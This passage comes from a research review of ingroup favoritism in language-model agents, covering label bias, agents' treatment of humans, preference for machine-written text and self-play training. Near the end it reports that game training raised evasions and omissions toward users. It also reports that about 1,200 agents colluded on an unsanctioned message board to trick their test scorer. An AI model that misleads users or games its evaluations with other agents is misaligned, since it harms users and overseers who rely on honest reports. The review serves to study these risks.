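| OLMo 2 | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

Agents that could not see the labels treated both groups alike. Visible labels produced a bias in every model, though even the largest, 0.100, was smaller than the effect of one compliment. The bias was still growing when the simulations ended. The program chose partners at random, so the bias did not come from agents' greater familiarity with members of their own group, unlike the bias in Köster and colleagues' red and blue agents.

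The agents excluded outsiders more than they attacked them. No model criticized or gossiped more often when it could see the labels. Llama 3.1 complimented its partner on about 85 percent of turns, but the rate was 12 percentage points higher for insiders than for outsiders, who got more neutral responses instead. Lee points out that an auditor would miss this by counting only the types of actions without checking who received them.

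The models also referred to the groups when they explained their choices. Between 7 and 31 percent of the explanations mentioned Kappa or Tilon when labels were visible, compared with at most 1.1 percent when they were hidden. Removing the labels from the list of trust scores, so that an agent saw only its own group and its current partner's, left between 34 and 80 percent of the bias.

Lee shows that visible labels can start favoritism, but not how much of the later bias comes from the label and how much from the agents' accumulated trust, because both were in the prompt on every turn. Compliments also required no sacrifice, so Chen's results suggest that the label may have had an unusually large effect. The limit on cooperation made help scarcer, and the average bias was lower in all six models. But an agent gained nothing by saving its help, so the limit did not reproduce the sacrifice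 in Chen's task. The six models are also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and some of the newer and larger models that Chen tested showed no label effect.

### When the prompt calls the other group human

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, asked whether agents would treat humans as a rival group. They adapted the payoff tables Tajfel used with schoolboys. The agent chooses one of thirteen columns, each of which sets the points for two recipients, and gets nothing itself. In one table, column 1 gives the first recipient 18 points and the second 6, column 4 gives them 15 and 9, and column 7 gives each of them 12.

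The researchers divided 64 agents into two groups. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose column 6.9 on average, almost an even split. When the first recipient was an insider and the second an outsider, the average was 4.2, which gave the insider about 15 points and the outsider 9. The agents also favored insiders in two other tables, most strongly where outsiders lost only half as much as insiders gained. The bias increased during the experiment.

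In a second condition, all 64 agents formed one group, and the prompt told them that the other group was entirely human. The bias disappeared in all three tables. In the table described above, the average choice between an insider and a human was column 6.7, which did not differ significantly from the choices within a group. The bias could return when the researchers led the agents to doubt that the others were human.

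Describing the outsiders as human reduced the agents' bias, whereas a preference for AI systems over humans should have increased it. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn from their training both a general habit of favoring their own group and a separate norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only when a model believes it is dealing with a human. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not trace the habit or the norm to the training. No humans took part, so the experiment shows how the models responded to the word "human," not how they would treat a real person in a game.

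Chen's finding applies directly here because the agents could hand out points without giving up any of their own. The bias between two groups of agents may therefore be larger than it would be if generosity reduced their own points. It is harder to attribute the fair treatment of humans to this setup, since such tasks usually exaggerate the effect of labels, but the agents also gave up nothing by being fair. When giving reduced their own points, Chen's agents kept a third or more of them if they had no history with the candidates, and agents might do the same when the other party is human.

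The experiment also gave the agents no example of how their group treats humans. Chen's agents copied what they saw, so an agent that watched others shortchange humans might do the same despite the norm. Testing this would require a version of Chen's costly task in which one group is human and the invented histories differ in how agents have treated that group. Ideally, the test would include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which ignored labels but followed invented histories.

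### A preference for machine-written text

A model can put people at a disadvantage even when it isn't told which party is human. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a language model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and the prompt did not reveal who had written each description. The models might have preferred the machine-written descriptions because they were better, so the researchers also asked people to choose. The table shows how often the models and the people chose the machine-written description.

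| Item | GPT-4's text, human judges | GPT-4's text, models | GPT-3.5's text, human judges | GPT-3.5's text, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

In five of the six comparisons, the models chose machine-written text more often than people did. The gap was largest for products, where people preferred the human-written descriptions. The human figures are rough because they come from only thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item.

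Many models also tended to pick whichever text came first. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this tendency favored neither kind of text, but it can still make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model picks the first text regardless of content in 80 percent of trials, and in the rest picks the machine-written text 90 percent of the time. Overall, it will choose the machine-written text in only 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 percent of trials.

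The models might be favoring their own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this with the same data. Each of the five models had judged texts by all five, which gives a grid of 25 scores for each type of item, like a cross-play table, with models' scores for their own text on the diagonal. For products, scores averaged 78.8 percent on the diagonal and 77.5 percent elsewhere, a difference of 1.3 points. Over all three types of item, the difference was 1.9 points, which could easily have been due to chance. The test would very probably have detected a difference of 5 points, but it could have missed one of 3 or less.

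The models thus all preferred machine-written text, whichever model had produced it. Familiarity is one likely reason, since Żatuchin cites research in which models gave higher ratings to text they could easily predict, regardless of who wrote it. Results differ when a text also reflects the answers a model would give on its own. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, models answered questions using two passages and relied more on passages they had written themselves, by about 15 points. Such a passage repeats the answer the model would already give, so agreement could explain the preference as well as authorship could.

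In these experiments, people who write unaided are at a disadvantage because of how their text reads. A person who has a language model write an advertisement gets the same advantage as a software agent. Laurito and colleagues warn that people may have to pay for access to a good model to avoid being passed over. That expense would exclude some people from sales and opportunities even if no model had a bias against humans as a group.

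### Language models trained by self-play

None of these experiments shows how competitive self-play affects a language model. Since 2025, several projects have trained models this way, mainly to improve their reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent. But all three games are zero-sum and have only two players, so a model never had an ally to favor or a third player to exclude.

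In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a small version of Hanabi, in which both players earn a point for each card they play correctly. The trained models improved at harder games, including a larger version of Hanabi, and at solving problems in teams of agents that debated or divided up the work. However, the researchers measured the Hanabi results in self-play, so those results cannot show whether a model had developed a private convention for hints.

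*Stratagem* (2026) builds on this approach, also using self-play to teach reasoning that carries over to other tasks, and *GameSmith* (2026) extends it by generating new zero-sum games. The tests in *SPIRAL* and *MARSHAL* measure whether self-play makes a model more capable. They do not compare how the model treats a copy of itself, a different model and a person when all three offer it the same reward.

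An earlier study, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024), did include people. It trained models on a negotiation game whose rewards could range from fully cooperative to strictly competitive. The models repeatedly played copies of themselves and learned to imitate their more successful games. Their scores with these copies rose to 14 to 17 times the original level. With humans, they scored 2.5 to 6 times as high as untrained models.

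Self-play therefore made the models better partners for people in the cooperative game, where a higher score benefits both sides, and better opponents in the competitive one. The improvement was much greater with copies, as one would expect if the models had developed conventions that people did not share. But the two ratios have different starting points, because an untrained model may do better with a person than with an equally inept copy. The ratios therefore do not show how large the gap between copies and people was after training, or whether the models treated people any differently.

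He and colleagues trained a small model on games with secret teams. They also tried a self-play version in which one model controlled both teams. After 40 training steps, the model won 69 percent of its games against a larger model it had never faced. Around step 90, its responses became so long that they hit the length limit, and training collapsed.

The researchers tested how training on the games affected ordinary conversation, using the main version of their model, which had not trained by self-play. In dialogues where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, outright lies fell from 47 to 31 percent during the reinforcement learning, but evasions and omissions rose from 27 to 45 percent. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly. In the games, the model had likewise learned to accuse innocent players more often and to make fewer claims that others could disprove. Training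 to beat opponents can thus change how a model misleads the people it is supposed to help. But no humans took part, and the tests do not measure favoritism, because they did not compare the model's honesty toward insiders with its honesty toward outsiders.

The same is true of a large case of unplanned cooperation, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board and worked together to trick the program that scored their tests. Greenblatt (2026) recounts the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of an August 2026 report by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. The agents had a common aim, and nobody gave them a choice between helping one another and helping an outsider who offered just as much.
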